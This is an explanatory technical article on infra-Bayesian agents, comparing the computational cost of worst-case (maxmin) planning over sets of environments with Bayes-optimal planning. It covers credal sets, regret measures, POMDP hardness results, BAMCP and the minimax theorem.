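# The computational cost of infra-Bayesian agents and the prospects for approximating them

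## Background: planning for the worst case over a set of environments

Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of how an agent can learn and act in a world too complex for it to model fully. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced it in 2020 as part of research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims that people intend. A Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to complete descriptions of the world, whereas each hypothesis of an infra-Bayesian agent is a set of possible worlds with no probabilities attached to them. The agent rates a plan by how well the plan does in the worst world in the set.

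Finding the best plan for a single known world can already take a great deal of computing. An infra-Bayesian agent must also find, for every plan, the world in which that plan does worst. Computer scientists call a problem intractable when the computing time grows so fast with the size of the problem that no realistic machine could solve large instances. Whether infra-Bayesian planning is intractable, and whether it is any harder than Bayesian planning, depends largely on the kind of set the agent plans over.

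### Environments, policies and priors

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns by acting and collecting rewards. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* uses the example of a bird facing three levers, each of which releases seeds with a fixed probability unknown to the bird. On every turn the agent takes an action $a$ (stepping on a lever) and receives an observation $o$ (seeds or no seeds). A history $h$ is the finite sequence of actions and observations up to some point. An environment $\mu$ is a rule that gives the probability $\mu(o \mid h, a)$ of observing $o$ after any history $h$ and action $a$. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives the agent's next action, possibly random, after any history.

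Both rules may depend on the whole past. A lever might release seeds for certain unless the bird stepped on it last time, in which case it pays out half the time. A policy and an environment together fix the probability of every history, by multiplication turn after turn, and so they also fix the expected total reward

$$V(\pi,\mu) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots\right],$$

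where $r_t$ is the reward on turn $t$. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number below one, makes later rewards count for less and keeps an endless sum finite.

For a known environment the best policy is simply the one with the highest $V$. A learner does not know its environment, and a Bayesian deals with this through a prior, a probability $\zeta(\mu)$ for each environment under consideration. The Bayes-optimal policy is the one with the highest expected value under that prior:

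$$\pi_{\text{Bayes}} \in \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{\mu} \zeta(\mu)\, V(\pi,\mu).$$

Because $V$ covers the agent's whole run, this sum includes the value of what the agent will learn. A lever with a poor record can be worth a few more tries if the prior leaves a fair chance that it is the best of the three. A Bayes-optimal bird makes these extra tries only when they raise its expected value over the whole run.

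### An agent smaller than its world

Most guarantees for Bayesian learners assume realizability, meaning that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. If it is, and the prior gives it positive probability, the agent's predictions about what will happen under its own policy converge to the truth. If it is not, the predictions may never settle. Suppose an agent takes a sequence of coin flips to be independent, with an unknown bias and every bias equally likely. After $N$ flips with $k$ tails, it gives the next flip a probability of $(k+1)/(N+2)$ of landing tails. Suppose the real sequence is one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails, and so on, with each run twice as long as the last. After those fifteen flips, the agent has seen ten tails and gives tails a probability of 11/17, but the next sixteen flips are all heads. At the end of every later run, the agent likewise gives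 a probability of about two-thirds to the side that just came up, and the next run consists entirely of the other side.

A person would spot that pattern, and one could add it to the agent's hypotheses, but no list of such additions would include an exact description of the real world. Appel and Kosoy (2025) observe in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that such a description would need an astronomically large number of states, and that the world's computational complexity far exceeds the agent's. An agent has to compute with all of its hypotheses, so each of them must take less computation than the agent itself, but a world that contains the agent takes at least as much. Self-reference also creates a paradox, which Kosoy described on the podcast AXRP in 2021. An agent with a perfect model of itself could look up what it is about to do and do something else.

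Other agents cause the same difficulty. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes two players, Alice and Bob, each of whom assumes that the other's strategy lies in some class. A strategy that learns to do well against everything in the class may itself fall outside the class. If Alice plays a strategy that does, Bob's assumption about her is false. Reflective oracles, idealised devices that let agents model one another, partly solve this problem, but on the AXRP podcast Kosoy called the solution fragile because the agents must agree beforehand on which oracle and what type of prior to use.

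When a learner's hypotheses don't include the true model, the standard response is agnostic learning, which assumes nothing about the environment and guarantees only that the learner will do about as well as the best policy in some fixed class. According to Kosoy and Pathak, the agnostic version of supervised learning, where a program learns to label examples, is often computationally intractable even though the realizable version is easy, and agnostic reinforcement learning usually needs more data than anyone could collect.

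Kosoy and Appel's 2020 proposal still assumes that one of the hypotheses is true, but a hypothesis need only constrain part of the world. The proposal was also motivated by an old family of puzzles about agents whose environment contains a predictor of their behaviour. Kosoy treats these as another failure of realizability, since an agent cannot fully predict its predictor. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives an everyday version in which human drivers come to anticipate an autonomous car's driving style and respond to that style as well as to each manoeuvre.

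### Credal sets and the maxmin rule

Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, is uncertainty to which the agent assigns no probabilities. This differs from assigning a probability with little confidence. Aryal and colleagues use it only for questions where the agent has no grounds for choosing a prior, and handle other uncertainty by ordinary averaging.

A credal set is a closed convex set of probability distributions, used when nothing justifies picking a single one. "Convex" means that the set contains every mixture of its members, and "closed" means that it includes its boundary. For one coin flip, a credal set is an interval, such as all chances of heads from 0.3 to 0.45. These ideas predate Kosoy and Appel's work in 2020. As Kosoy and Pathak recount, the philosopher Isaac Levi coined the term, Peter Walley built a general theory around such sets, and Itzhak Gilboa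 and David Schmeidler derived the matching decision rule from axioms about preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) also describes models of this type as having a long history. Kosoy and Appel added the connection to reinforcement learning, where an agent acts many times and has to learn which hypothesis holds.

The lower expectation of a quantity $f$ is its smallest expected value over all distributions in the credal set $\Psi$:

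$$\underline{\mathbb{E}}_{\Psi}[f] = \min_{P \in \Psi} \mathbb{E}_{P}[f].$$

Applied to policies and a set $\mathcal{E}$ of environments, this yields the maxmin rule, which is to choose the policy whose lowest expected value over the set is highest:

$$\pi_{\text{maxmin}} \in \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\mu \in \mathcal{E}} V(\pi,\mu).$$

Maximin over rewards is the same rule as minimax over losses. Requiring the set of environments to be convex does not change a policy's worst-case value. The policy's value in a mixture of two environments lies between its values in the two, so adding mixtures to the set never lowers the minimum.

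Suppose an agent can accept or refuse a bet on a coin whose chance of heads $p$ lies somewhere between 0.4 and 0.8. If it accepts, it wins a dollar on heads and loses a dollar on tails, so its expected gain is $2p - 1$ dollars. A Bayesian with a uniform prior over the interval has an average $p$ of 0.6, expects to gain 20 cents, and bets. A maxmin agent judges the bet by its worst case, $p = 0.4$, where it loses 20 cents on average, and refuses. The expected gain is positive on three-quarters of the interval, but the maxmin agent has no prior to turn that fraction into a probability.

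An agent that held only this one set would also never find out more. Offer it a thousand flips of the same coin, and it turns down every bet, since any policy that ever bets has a negative expected total if $p$ is 0.4. Infra-Bayesian agents escape this paralysis by holding many sets at once, $\mathcal{E}_1, \mathcal{E}_2, \dots$, with a prior over the sets. The agent then maximises

$$\sum_{k} \zeta_k \min_{\mu \in \mathcal{E}_k} V(\pi,\mu).$$

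Suppose the agent gives probability one half to the hypothesis that $p$ is exactly 0.8, and one half to the hypothesis that $p$ is anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8. A single bet is now worth 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.2 dollars, so the agent bets. It can then decide about later bets based on the results of earlier ones.

In this formula, a hypothesis under which every policy ends equally badly adds the same constant to every policy's score, so the agent's choice depends only on the hypotheses under which its actions matter. This also answers a common complaint about worst-case reasoning, that the worst case is always some catastrophe nobody can do anything about. A disaster that some burdensome precaution would soften can still influence the agent, and how much depends on the disaster's prior probability.

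Kosoy explained on AXRP how to combine the prior and its hypotheses into a single set. This set contains every average, weighted by the prior, that can be formed by choosing one member from each hypothesis. An agent with a prior can therefore also be treated as choosing a policy against the worst case over one set, though that set may be far more complicated than the individual hypotheses. Updating these beliefs on observations requires a-measures, which are somewhat richer objects than credal sets.

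### Three kinds of regret

Learning theorists score an agent by regret, its shortfall from some benchmark. Ordinary regret uses the best policy for the environment that the agent is actually in:

$$\text{Reg}(\pi,\mu) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi',\mu) - V(\pi,\mu).$$

If the coin's chance of heads is 0.8, an agent that refuses the bet has an ordinary regret of 60 cents. The Bayesian regret is the average of the ordinary regret over a prior, and the Bayes-optimal policy minimizes it.

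Infra-Bayesian work mostly uses a gentler benchmark. Maximin regret is the shortfall of a learner's reward from the best worst-case value that a true set-valued hypothesis guarantees. If the true environment $\mu$ lies in the set $\mathcal{E}$, it equals

$$\max_{\pi'} \min_{\mu' \in \mathcal{E}} V(\pi',\mu') \;-\; V(\pi,\mu),$$

and a bound on it has to hold for every $\mu$ in $\mathcal{E}$. The learner competes with someone who knows which set is true and nothing more. In the coin example the benchmark is zero, the value of refusing. An agent that bets falls 20 cents short of it when $p$ is 0.4 and beats it by 60 cents when $p$ is 0.8.

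A practical reason to use maximin regret, the easier benchmark, is that it avoids an impossibility result. The usual measure when an adversary controls the environment is regret against the best action in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy cite a family of problems in which any learner's regret by that measure must grow exponentially with the length of an episode.

Minimax regret, despite the similar name, is a rule for choosing policies. It tells the agent to minimise the largest shortfall, over environments, from the best policy for each environment:

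$$\pi_{\text{regret}} \in \arg\min_{\pi} \max_{\mu \in \mathcal{E}} \text{Reg}(\pi,\mu).$$

In the coin example, the largest regret is 60 cents if the agent refuses the bet and 20 cents if it accepts. An agent that is allowed to randomise can reduce this to 15 cents by betting with probability three-quarters. All amounts in the table are in expected dollars.

| Policy | Value if p = 0.4 | Value if p = 0.8 | Value under a uniform prior | Worst value | Largest ordinary regret |
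|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Bet | −0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.20 |
| Bet with probability 3/4 | −0.15 | 0.45 | 0.15 | −0.15 | 0.15 |

The maxmin rule picks the first row, the Bayesian the second and minimax regret the third.

### What a partial hypothesis is good for

Kosoy's stock example on AXRP is an endless sequence of bits and the hypothesis that every second bit is zero. The corresponding credal set contains all distributions that give probability one to zeros in the even positions. The hypothesis can be true whatever the odd bits are, even if no computer could generate them. A single distribution can't leave the odd bits unspecified in this way, because it must assign them probabilities. The same is true of an average over the set, which is also a single distribution. Bounded agents can only work with distributions that take little compute, so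 Bayesian agents hold what Kosoy calls a "dogmatic belief" that the world has low complexity.

The example makes the Bayesian's position look worse than it is. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* cites a 2011 theorem by Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane, which shows that Solomonoff induction, an idealised Bayesian predictor that favours simple programs, learns the regular bits whatever the other bits do. But Solomonoff induction is uncomputable, and the theorem concerns passive prediction, in which the agent's actions have no effect. There is no such result for computationally bounded agents whose actions affect their environment.

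Partial hypotheses help an agent choose actions because the maxmin value is a lower bound. If the true environment is in the set, an agent that follows the set's maxmin policy earns at least that value on average, however the undescribed part of the world behaves. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes an agent with two actions, one of which always wastes a unit of reward. The agent's actions do not affect its observations, which are bad on every turn whose number is square-free (not divisible by any square greater than 1) and good on all other turns. A learner whose hypotheses are exact models with finitely many states gives this sequence almost no probability. Such a learner can have low ordinary regret under all of its hypotheses and still have a flaw that makes it choose the wasteful action for as long as the sequence lasts.

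We can now add the partial hypothesis that the observation is good on every turn whose number is divisible by 4 or 9, which leaves the other turns open. In the worst environment that satisfies it, two-thirds of the turns are bad. If an agent loses one unit on each bad turn, an agent that never takes the wasteful action loses at most 0.67 per turn on average. The real sequence also satisfies the hypothesis, and because about 61% of numbers are square-free, the flawed agent would lose 1.61 per turn on it. An agent with low maximin regret under this hypothesis therefore can't have the flaw, even though the hypothesis describes only a third of the sequence.

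The guarantee still allows the agent to lose the difference between 0.61 and 0.67. This gap is wide when the undescribed part of the world goes much better than the worst case. The same essay gives the example of an agent that knows hot stoves burn, has a run of good luck that none of its hypotheses accounts for, and touches the stove, yet still does no worse than its guarantee. The essay calls the general guarantees now provable for infra-Bayesian learners "pretty weak", though stronger than the classical ones. Appel and Kosoy offer a partial remedy. Several hypotheses can be true of the same environment, and a learner with low maximin regret on all of them earns, on average, at least about as much as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees. A richer set of hypotheses therefore narrows the gap, but it also gives the agent more to compute.

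Appel and Kosoy's example of a robot shows how such hypotheses might arise in practice. Fixed probabilities describe the robot's movements and the objects it handles fairly well. The people around it are harder to describe this way, and their behaviour may depend on how the robot treated them before, so the model gives only a set of distributions for what they will do.

### Two costs: data and computation

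An agent needs data and computation to make good decisions. It gathers data by acting for some number of turns before it knows enough to decide well. Computation is the number of steps its program takes to choose each action. An agent can need little of one but an impractical amount of the other.

The growth rate of regret indicates how much data an agent needs to perform well. If total regret over $T$ rounds grows more slowly than $T$, the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. If total regret is proportional to $\sqrt{T}$, halving the average shortfall takes four times as many rounds. For some classes of hypotheses, no amount of data is enough. Suppose that in one environment a first step to the left leads to reward forever and a first step to the right leads to none, while in another environment the reverse is true. The agent has to take that step before it can learn which environment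 it is in, so no policy has low regret in both.

Planning, the task of finding the maxmin policy when the agent already knows its set of environments, requires computation but no data. When the agent must also learn which set is true, it needs both. Appel and Kosoy prove that a moderate amount of data is enough for a learner in a broad range of problems, but they state that their algorithm is not computationally efficient.

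Kosoy and Pathak define efficiency in terms of both running time and regret. They study bandits, problems in which the possible outcomes in a round depend only on the action in that round. Their learner is a program that takes the history and a description of the problem and returns the next action. It counts as computationally efficient if its running time is polynomial in the length of the description and the number of rounds $T$, and if its regret is at most a polynomial in the length of the description times $T^{1-\alpha}$ for some fixed $\alpha > 0$. If regret only had to grow more slowly than $T$, an impractically slow learner could qualify by delaying its long calculation until enough rounds had passed to meet the running-time bound.

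In complexity theory, an algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the input, such as its square or cube. A program that examines every possible history does not run in polynomial time. With two actions and two observations, there are $4^n$ histories of length $n$, which is over a trillion at twenty turns.

A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem would make all of those problems solvable in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists.

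A problem is PSPACE-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with polynomial memory and no limit on time. The problems solvable this way include all those whose solutions can be checked quickly. Most researchers believe they also include harder problems, for which even a correct answer may have no short proof.

Both kinds of hardness concern the worst inputs of a given size. A planning problem that is NP-hard in general can be easy for sets of environments with a convenient structure. Accepting a slightly worse policy can sometimes avoid the difficulty too, though for some problems finding a roughly optimal answer is as hard as finding the best one.

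## The Bayes-optimal planner as the baseline

Discussions that call worst-case planning impractical often leave out how much computation the Bayesian alternative requires. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) describes the non-Bayesian methods then available for handling model errors as either very conservative or computationally infeasible, and offers a probability distribution over models as a promising alternative. The survey later describes computing a Bayes-optimal policy in advance as clearly intractable for most domains. Maxmin planning should therefore be judged by how much difficulty it adds to a problem that is already hard.

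### Turning an unknown process into a known one

A Markov decision process, or MDP, is an environment in which the agent sees the current state, and the next state depends only on that state and the agent's action. Its transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$ give the chance of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ after action $a$, and a function $R(s,a)$ gives the reward. An agent that knows these numbers can find the best policy from the Bellman equation,

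$$V(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \Big],$$

which sets the value of a state equal to the best available total of immediate reward and discounted future value. If the process runs for a fixed number of steps, the agent solves the last step first and works backwards. The work grows only polynomially with the number of states.

The difficulty starts when the agent does not know $P$. In the Chain problem, a common test from a 2000 paper by Malcolm Strens, five states stand in a row. One action moves the agent a step to the right with probability 0.8 and sends it back to the start with probability 0.2, and the other action reverses these odds. Going back to the start gives a reward of 2, while the far end gives 10 on every step until the agent slips back. An agent that knows the odds always takes the first action, but one that doesn't must use some steps to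 learn them and decide how many steps the information is worth.

A Bayesian agent represents its uncertainty by a belief $b$, a probability distribution over the MDPs it might be in, and applies Bayes' rule after every transition. Now treat the pair $(s,b)$ as a single state, which the literature calls a hyper-state. The agent does not know the true transition probabilities, but it can compute the probability of each next state by averaging over its belief:

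$$P_b(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_{\mu} b(\mu)\, P_\mu(s' \mid s,a).$$

Once the next state $s'$ is known, Bayes' rule fixes the next belief $b'$ exactly. As Grover (2022), in *Efficient Bayesian Planning*, points out, an action can therefore lead to at most as many hyper-states as the original process has states. The hyper-states form an MDP with completely known dynamics, the Bayes-adaptive MDP, and its Bellman equation is

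$$V(s,b) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P_b(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s',b') \Big].$$

A policy that solves the equation is Bayes-optimal. The equation contains no separate term for exploration, because the value of an informative action already includes the higher values of the hyper-states it leads to, where the agent can choose better. Learning becomes a planning problem with a vast number of states.

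### Counting beliefs for two levers

A bandit with two levers shows how large the number gets in an easy case. Each lever pays one unit with a fixed unknown probability, and the agent starts with a uniform prior over each probability. The agent's belief depends only on four counts, the wins and losses on each lever, and not on the order of past pulls. As with the coin of unknown bias, a lever with $w$ wins and $l$ losses pays on the next pull with probability $(w+1)/(w+l+2)$.

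After $n$ pulls the four counts add up to $n$, so there are $\binom{n+3}{3}$ possible combinations of counts. There are $4^n$ raw histories, as before.

| Pulls so far | Belief states | Raw histories |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 16 |
| 10 | 286 | 1,048,576 |
| 20 | 1,771 | about 1.1 trillion |
| 100 | 176,851 | about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ |

An exact planner for a run of 100 pulls has to evaluate every belief state in which a pull remains, about 4.4 million. A laptop can do that by working backwards from the last pull.

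In one of these states, lever A has five wins and four losses, the agent has never tried lever B, and two pulls remain. A's chance of winning is 6/11 and B's is 1/2, so an agent that looked only one pull ahead would choose A. If the agent pulls A first, no result can make B strictly better for the second pull, so the expected total is 12/11, or 72/66. If it pulls B first, a win raises B's chance to 2/3 and the agent stays with B, while after a loss it switches to A. The expected total is then 1/2 + 1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 6/11 = 73/66, so the Bayes-optimal agent pulls B first and gains 1/66 of a win on average over the agent that looks one pull ahead.

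Bandits with independent levers and an endless discounted future have a further shortcut, the Gittins index. A lever's index is the sure payment per pull that would make the agent indifferent between the payment and the lever. The agent can compute each lever's index separately and pull the lever with the highest. Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*, give the example of a lever that has won 16 times and lost 18, starting from a uniform prior. It pays with probability 0.472, but at a discount factor of 0.95 its index is 0.5044, so the Bayes-optimal agent prefers it to a sure payment of half a unit per pull.

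In a general MDP the agent's actions also move it between states, so its belief must include a count for every combination of state, action and next state. Five states and two actions give fifty counts. After twenty transitions there are at most about 10¹⁷ possible sets of counts, compared with 10²⁰ raw histories, so merging histories with equal counts no longer makes the problem tractable. A grid with a hundred states and four actions requires 40,000 counts if any state might follow any other.

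### What the hardness theorems cover

A large state space does not prove that a problem is hard, since a shortcut like the Gittins index might exist. The hardness theorems come from the study of partially observed Markov decision processes, or POMDPs, in which the agent receives only an observation that depends on a hidden state. A Bayesian planner in an unknown MDP faces a POMDP in which the hidden part is the identity of the MDP, which is drawn at random at the start and never changes, and the visible part is the ordinary state. A single hypothesis can also be a POMDP, because an environment may depend on the whole history. Even an agent that is certain of such a hypothesis has to plan without observing the hidden state.

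*The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) compares planning with a visible state to planning with a partially observed one. When the state is visible, researchers already knew how to compute an optimal policy in polynomial time, whether the horizon is finite, infinite with discounting, or infinite with average cost. The paper shows that all three versions are among the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time, so they probably have no highly parallel algorithm. When the state is partially observed and the horizon is finite, the problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning that it is PSPACE-hard and that polynomial memory suffices to solve it. The paper also proves that, under standard but unproven assumptions, no amount of computation in advance would let an agent carry out an optimal policy with polynomial time and memory while acting.

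Planning is still hard when a nearly optimal policy is enough. *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (2022) cites proofs that approximating the optimal value to within a constant is also PSPACE-hard. Considering only policies with short descriptions leaves the problem hard too. According to *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies*, finding the best such policy over a finite number of steps is complete for NP^PP, a class that includes all of NP.

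*Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* gives a much faster algorithm for processes in which any two different beliefs about the hidden state lead to noticeably different observations. An unknown MDP fails this condition because two candidate MDPs can share the current state, in which case the agent's current observation is the same in both.

Unknown MDPs are a special case of POMDPs, but planning for them is still hard. In a latent MDP, the true MDP is drawn from a short list with known probabilities and hidden from the planner, so the planner has an explicit prior. *Horizon-Free and Variance-Dependent Reinforcement Learning for Latent Markov Decision Processes* (2022) credits Steimle and colleagues with proving that finding the optimal policy is PSPACE-hard in the worst case, and adds that storing the policy can take exponential space. *RL for Latent MDPs* (2021) reports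 that even finding the best policy that uses only the current state is NP-hard.

With no limit on the number of steps, the problem can be undecidable. Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999), in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning*, started from probabilistic finite automata, which move at random between a finite set of states as they read a string of letters. No algorithm can determine, for every such automaton, whether some string makes it accept with more than a given probability. When the letters are treated as actions and the automaton's state is hidden, this is the question of whether some plan succeeds with more than that probability. Their 2003 paper, *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, shows that infinite-horizon POMDPs are undecidable under discounted reward, undiscounted total reward, average reward, and the goal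 of avoiding certain states.

For discounted reward, this result concerns the exact question of whether some policy reaches a threshold. The 2003 paper extends undecidability to approximation only for undiscounted objectives. With discounting, an agent can ignore the distant future and lose at most a known amount of value. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.95, everything after step 104 is worth less than 0.1 in total, so a finite calculation gives the value to that accuracy, though it may take too long to be practical. The theorem is also about POMDPs in general, so it does not by itself settle whether the problem is undecidable for a fully observed MDP drawn from a list.

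A Bayesian who is certain of one POMDP and a maxmin agent whose set contains only that POMDP have the same planning problem. PSPACE-hardness and undecidability therefore apply to both agents, and pessimism causes neither.

### Searching without building the whole tree

An agent that is already acting needs a good action only for its current hyper-state. It can look ahead by building a tree of possible actions and outcomes, but a full tree grows exponentially with its depth. An older method called sparse sampling draws a fixed number of outcomes for each action instead of listing them all. Its accuracy does not depend on the number of states. But with four actions, five sampled outcomes for each, and a depth of ten, the tree still has about ten trillion leaves.

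Bayes-adaptive Monte Carlo planning, or BAMCP, which Guez and colleagues introduced in 2012, grows the tree unevenly and spends most of its effort on promising branches. Each simulation has four steps:

1. The planner draws one complete MDP at random from its current belief and uses it for the whole simulation.
2. It moves down the existing tree. At each node it takes the action with the highest sum of average past return and a bonus, $c\sqrt{\log N / N_a}$, where $N$ counts visits to the node, $N_a$ counts the times it has tried the action there, and $c$ is a constant. The sampled MDP supplies the next state.
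3. At a situation that is not yet in the tree, it adds a node and plays on with a cheap default policy until discounting makes further rewards negligible.
4. It adds the resulting return to the averages of all the actions it took within the tree.

When time runs out, the agent takes the action with the best average at the root. It then observes the real outcome, updates its belief and searches again.

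The planner never applies Bayes' rule inside the tree, where it would take a lot of computation, but the values still reflect what the agent would have learned because the tree filters the samples. For an untried lever with a uniform prior, each simulation draws a payout probability $p$ and wins with probability $p$, so simulations with a high $p$ reach the "win" node more often. The average $p$ among those that reach it is 2/3, the value that Bayes' rule gives after one win. Guez and colleagues proved that this holds at every node.

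BAMCP also draws an MDP's probabilities only as a simulation needs them, since a simulation may use only a few. This made the search 35 times faster in a maze with 264 states and allowed the planner to handle an infinite grid. On a ten-by-ten grid with a limit of one second of planning per step, BAMCP collected 32.7 units of reward in 2,000 steps, while the best of three competing Bayesian methods collected 21.8.

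The accompanying theorem shows that, as the number of simulations goes to infinity, the estimated value at the root converges to the Bayes-optimal value, up to a small error that depends on where the simulations stop. Once the number of visits $N$ is large enough, the bias shrinks in proportion to $\log N / N$, but the theorem does not specify how large $N$ must be. Guez and colleagues acknowledge that no finite-time regret bound exists for the search rule, and that the rule can go wrong for long periods when the best policy lies in a part of the tree that otherwise looks poor. The hardness results make a general bound unlikely, because if a polynomial number of quick simulations always produced a nearly optimal action, BAMCP would solve PSPACE-hard problems efficiently.

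In their bandit tests, convergence was slow when two actions had almost the same value. This happened with the lever whose index was 0.5044, but the wrong choice there loses less than 0.05% of the value. Slow convergence matters more when a large reward comes only after a long sequence of unrewarding steps.

The guarantee also takes the prior as given. On the infinite grid, each row and column had its own hidden tendency to contain rewards. An agent whose prior swapped the row and column settings earned less than one with the correct prior, although both searched for the Bayes-optimal policy under their own priors. A separate problem is that even learning to predict can be computationally hard when the prior covers a richer class, such as all programs with a bounded running time.

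Some methods obtain finite bounds by relaxing the goal. In 2009, Zico Kolter and Andrew Ng proposed the Bayesian Exploration Bonus, which replaces the uncertain MDP with its average under the current belief and adds a reward for actions the agent has rarely tried. The agent then plans over ordinary states, which takes polynomial time. For a planning horizon of $H$ steps and tolerance $\varepsilon$, the agent's value is within $\varepsilon$ of the Bayes-optimal value on all but about $|S||A|H^6/\varepsilon^2$ steps, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. With five states, two actions, a horizon of 20 and a tolerance of 0.1, the formula gives 64 billion steps on which the agent may fall short. An agent can therefore avoid the computational barrier if it is allowed to act poorly for long enough, but Bayes-optimal exploration is supposed to help during the early steps.

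### Approximate planning in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still treat exact Bayesian planning as out of reach. *EUBRL* (2025) describes a common shortcut in which the agent plans in the average MDP with its belief held fixed, then updates the belief and plans again. Without an added incentive to explore, an agent using this shortcut chooses lever A in the two-pull example above, because it plans as if it would learn nothing from B. In *Reflect-then-Plan* (2025), agents that learn from recorded data use an approximate belief over the environment's dynamics. *VariBASed* (2026) combines learned beliefs with sampling-based planning, and uses more computation for planning during training so that the network learns from better examples. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a related approach, which trains a network across many tasks until it behaves roughly Bayes-optimally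 without an explicit search.

BAMCP is still in use. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Hau and Abate, 2026) extended it to tasks such as visiting three places in order. On a slippery ten-by-ten grid, the extended version succeeded 99.8% of the time after 75 training episodes. Standard BAMCP succeeded only 7.8% of the time after 75 episodes, because its search tree did not record which places the agent had already visited. A method without a model of the environment needed 125 episodes to reach 99.5%, so planning required less data but more computation per step.

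The grid has a hundred states, the same number as one of the 2012 benchmarks. For a continuous task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, Hau and Abate trained several neural networks to predict the dynamics and represented the belief as a probability for each network. Updating this belief takes little compute, but the method assumes realizability, which here means that one of only a handful of networks matches the true dynamics.

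Planners can handle larger problems when the agent knows the dynamics and only the state is hidden. Most planners for such problems represent a belief by a set of sampled states, called particles. They discard particles that fit the observations badly and duplicate those that fit well, so the set tends to collapse onto a few distinct states. The number of particles needed to prevent this can grow exponentially with the dimension of the state. Some planners pass only the particles' averages and spreads to their neural networks, which loses other information. *Belief Embedding Tree Search* (Solinas, Haluška and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two cells that may contain objects. The beliefs "exactly one cell is full" and "both are full or both are empty" can each give every cell a one-half probability of being full, but an action that is rewarded only when both are full is worthless under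 the first belief and valuable under the second.

The planner built by Solinas and colleagues stores each belief as a vector that a neural network has learned to produce. To update a belief, the planner generates particles from the vector, moves them according to the known dynamics, reweights them by the new observation and encodes the result as a new vector. Other networks generate candidate actions and estimate values at the leaves of the search tree. Solinas and colleagues compared their planner with four others on six configurations of three test problems. It was competitive or best on all six, while each of the others fell far behind on at least one.

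One of the six was a version of RockSample, in which a rover must find out which of twenty rocks are valuable. There are about a million possible combinations of valuable rocks, and the planner beat every method it was compared with by a large margin, even when it used only its policy network, without search. The results don't include a bound on how far the planner's policy is from the Bayes-optimal one. If the particles miss most of the true belief in a single update, the approximation can fail irrecoverably, though Solinas and colleagues report that this happens only in extreme cases, such as when beliefs are far from those used in training.

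## Exact maxmin planning over an arbitrary set of environments

When a maxmin agent's set is a short list of environments, a Bayesian planner can do nearly all of the computation, and taking the minimum requires only a modest number of extra runs of that planner. For larger sets, even finding the worst environment for one fixed policy may be intractable.

### The least favourable prior

Game theorists treat the minimum as the move of an opponent, nature, who sees the agent's policy and then picks the environment. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) uses a small example that amounts to a choice between two buttons. One button leads to a state with a reward of 1, the other leads to a state with a reward of 0, and the agent then returns to the buttons. The set contains two environments, one for each way of assigning the buttons to these states, and the assignment stays fixed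 during a run.

With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that knew the assignment would earn 4.74. An agent that doesn't know it can press a random button, see what happens, and press the correct button from then on, which earns an average of 4.29 in each environment. If it always tried the left button first, it would earn 4.74 in one environment and 3.84 in the other.

A Bayesian agent that gives one of the assignments probability $q \ge 1/2$ presses the likelier button first and expects to earn $0.9q + 3.84$. This is lowest at $q = 1/2$, where it equals the maxmin value of 4.29. The even prior is therefore the least favourable prior, meaning the one under which the best policy's expected earnings are lowest.

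The two numbers agree because of the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928 for finite games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Suppose there are finitely many environments, states and actions, and a fixed number of steps. Then there are finitely many deterministic policies $\pi_j$, and a table can list the value $V(\pi_j,\mu_i)$ of each policy in each environment. If the agent picks row $j$ with probability $q_j$ and nature picks column $i$ with probability $\beta_i$, the theorem states that

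$$\max_{q}\min_{\beta}\sum_{j,i} q_j\,\beta_i\,V(\pi_j,\mu_i) \;=\; \min_{\beta}\max_{q}\sum_{j,i} q_j\,\beta_i\,V(\pi_j,\mu_i).$$

On the left, nature already knows $q$, so it gains nothing by randomising and can pick the single worst environment. The left side is therefore the maxmin value. On the right, the agent already knows $\beta$, so its best reply is the Bayes-optimal policy for the prior $\beta$. An agent that draws a deterministic policy at the start behaves just like one that randomises action by action, a result called Kuhn's theorem, so the equation becomes

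$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\mu} V(\pi,\mu) \;=\; \min_{\beta}\max_{\pi}\sum_{\mu}\beta(\mu)\,V(\pi,\mu).$$

In *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues prove this version for finite sets of MDPs with known rewards and a finite horizon.

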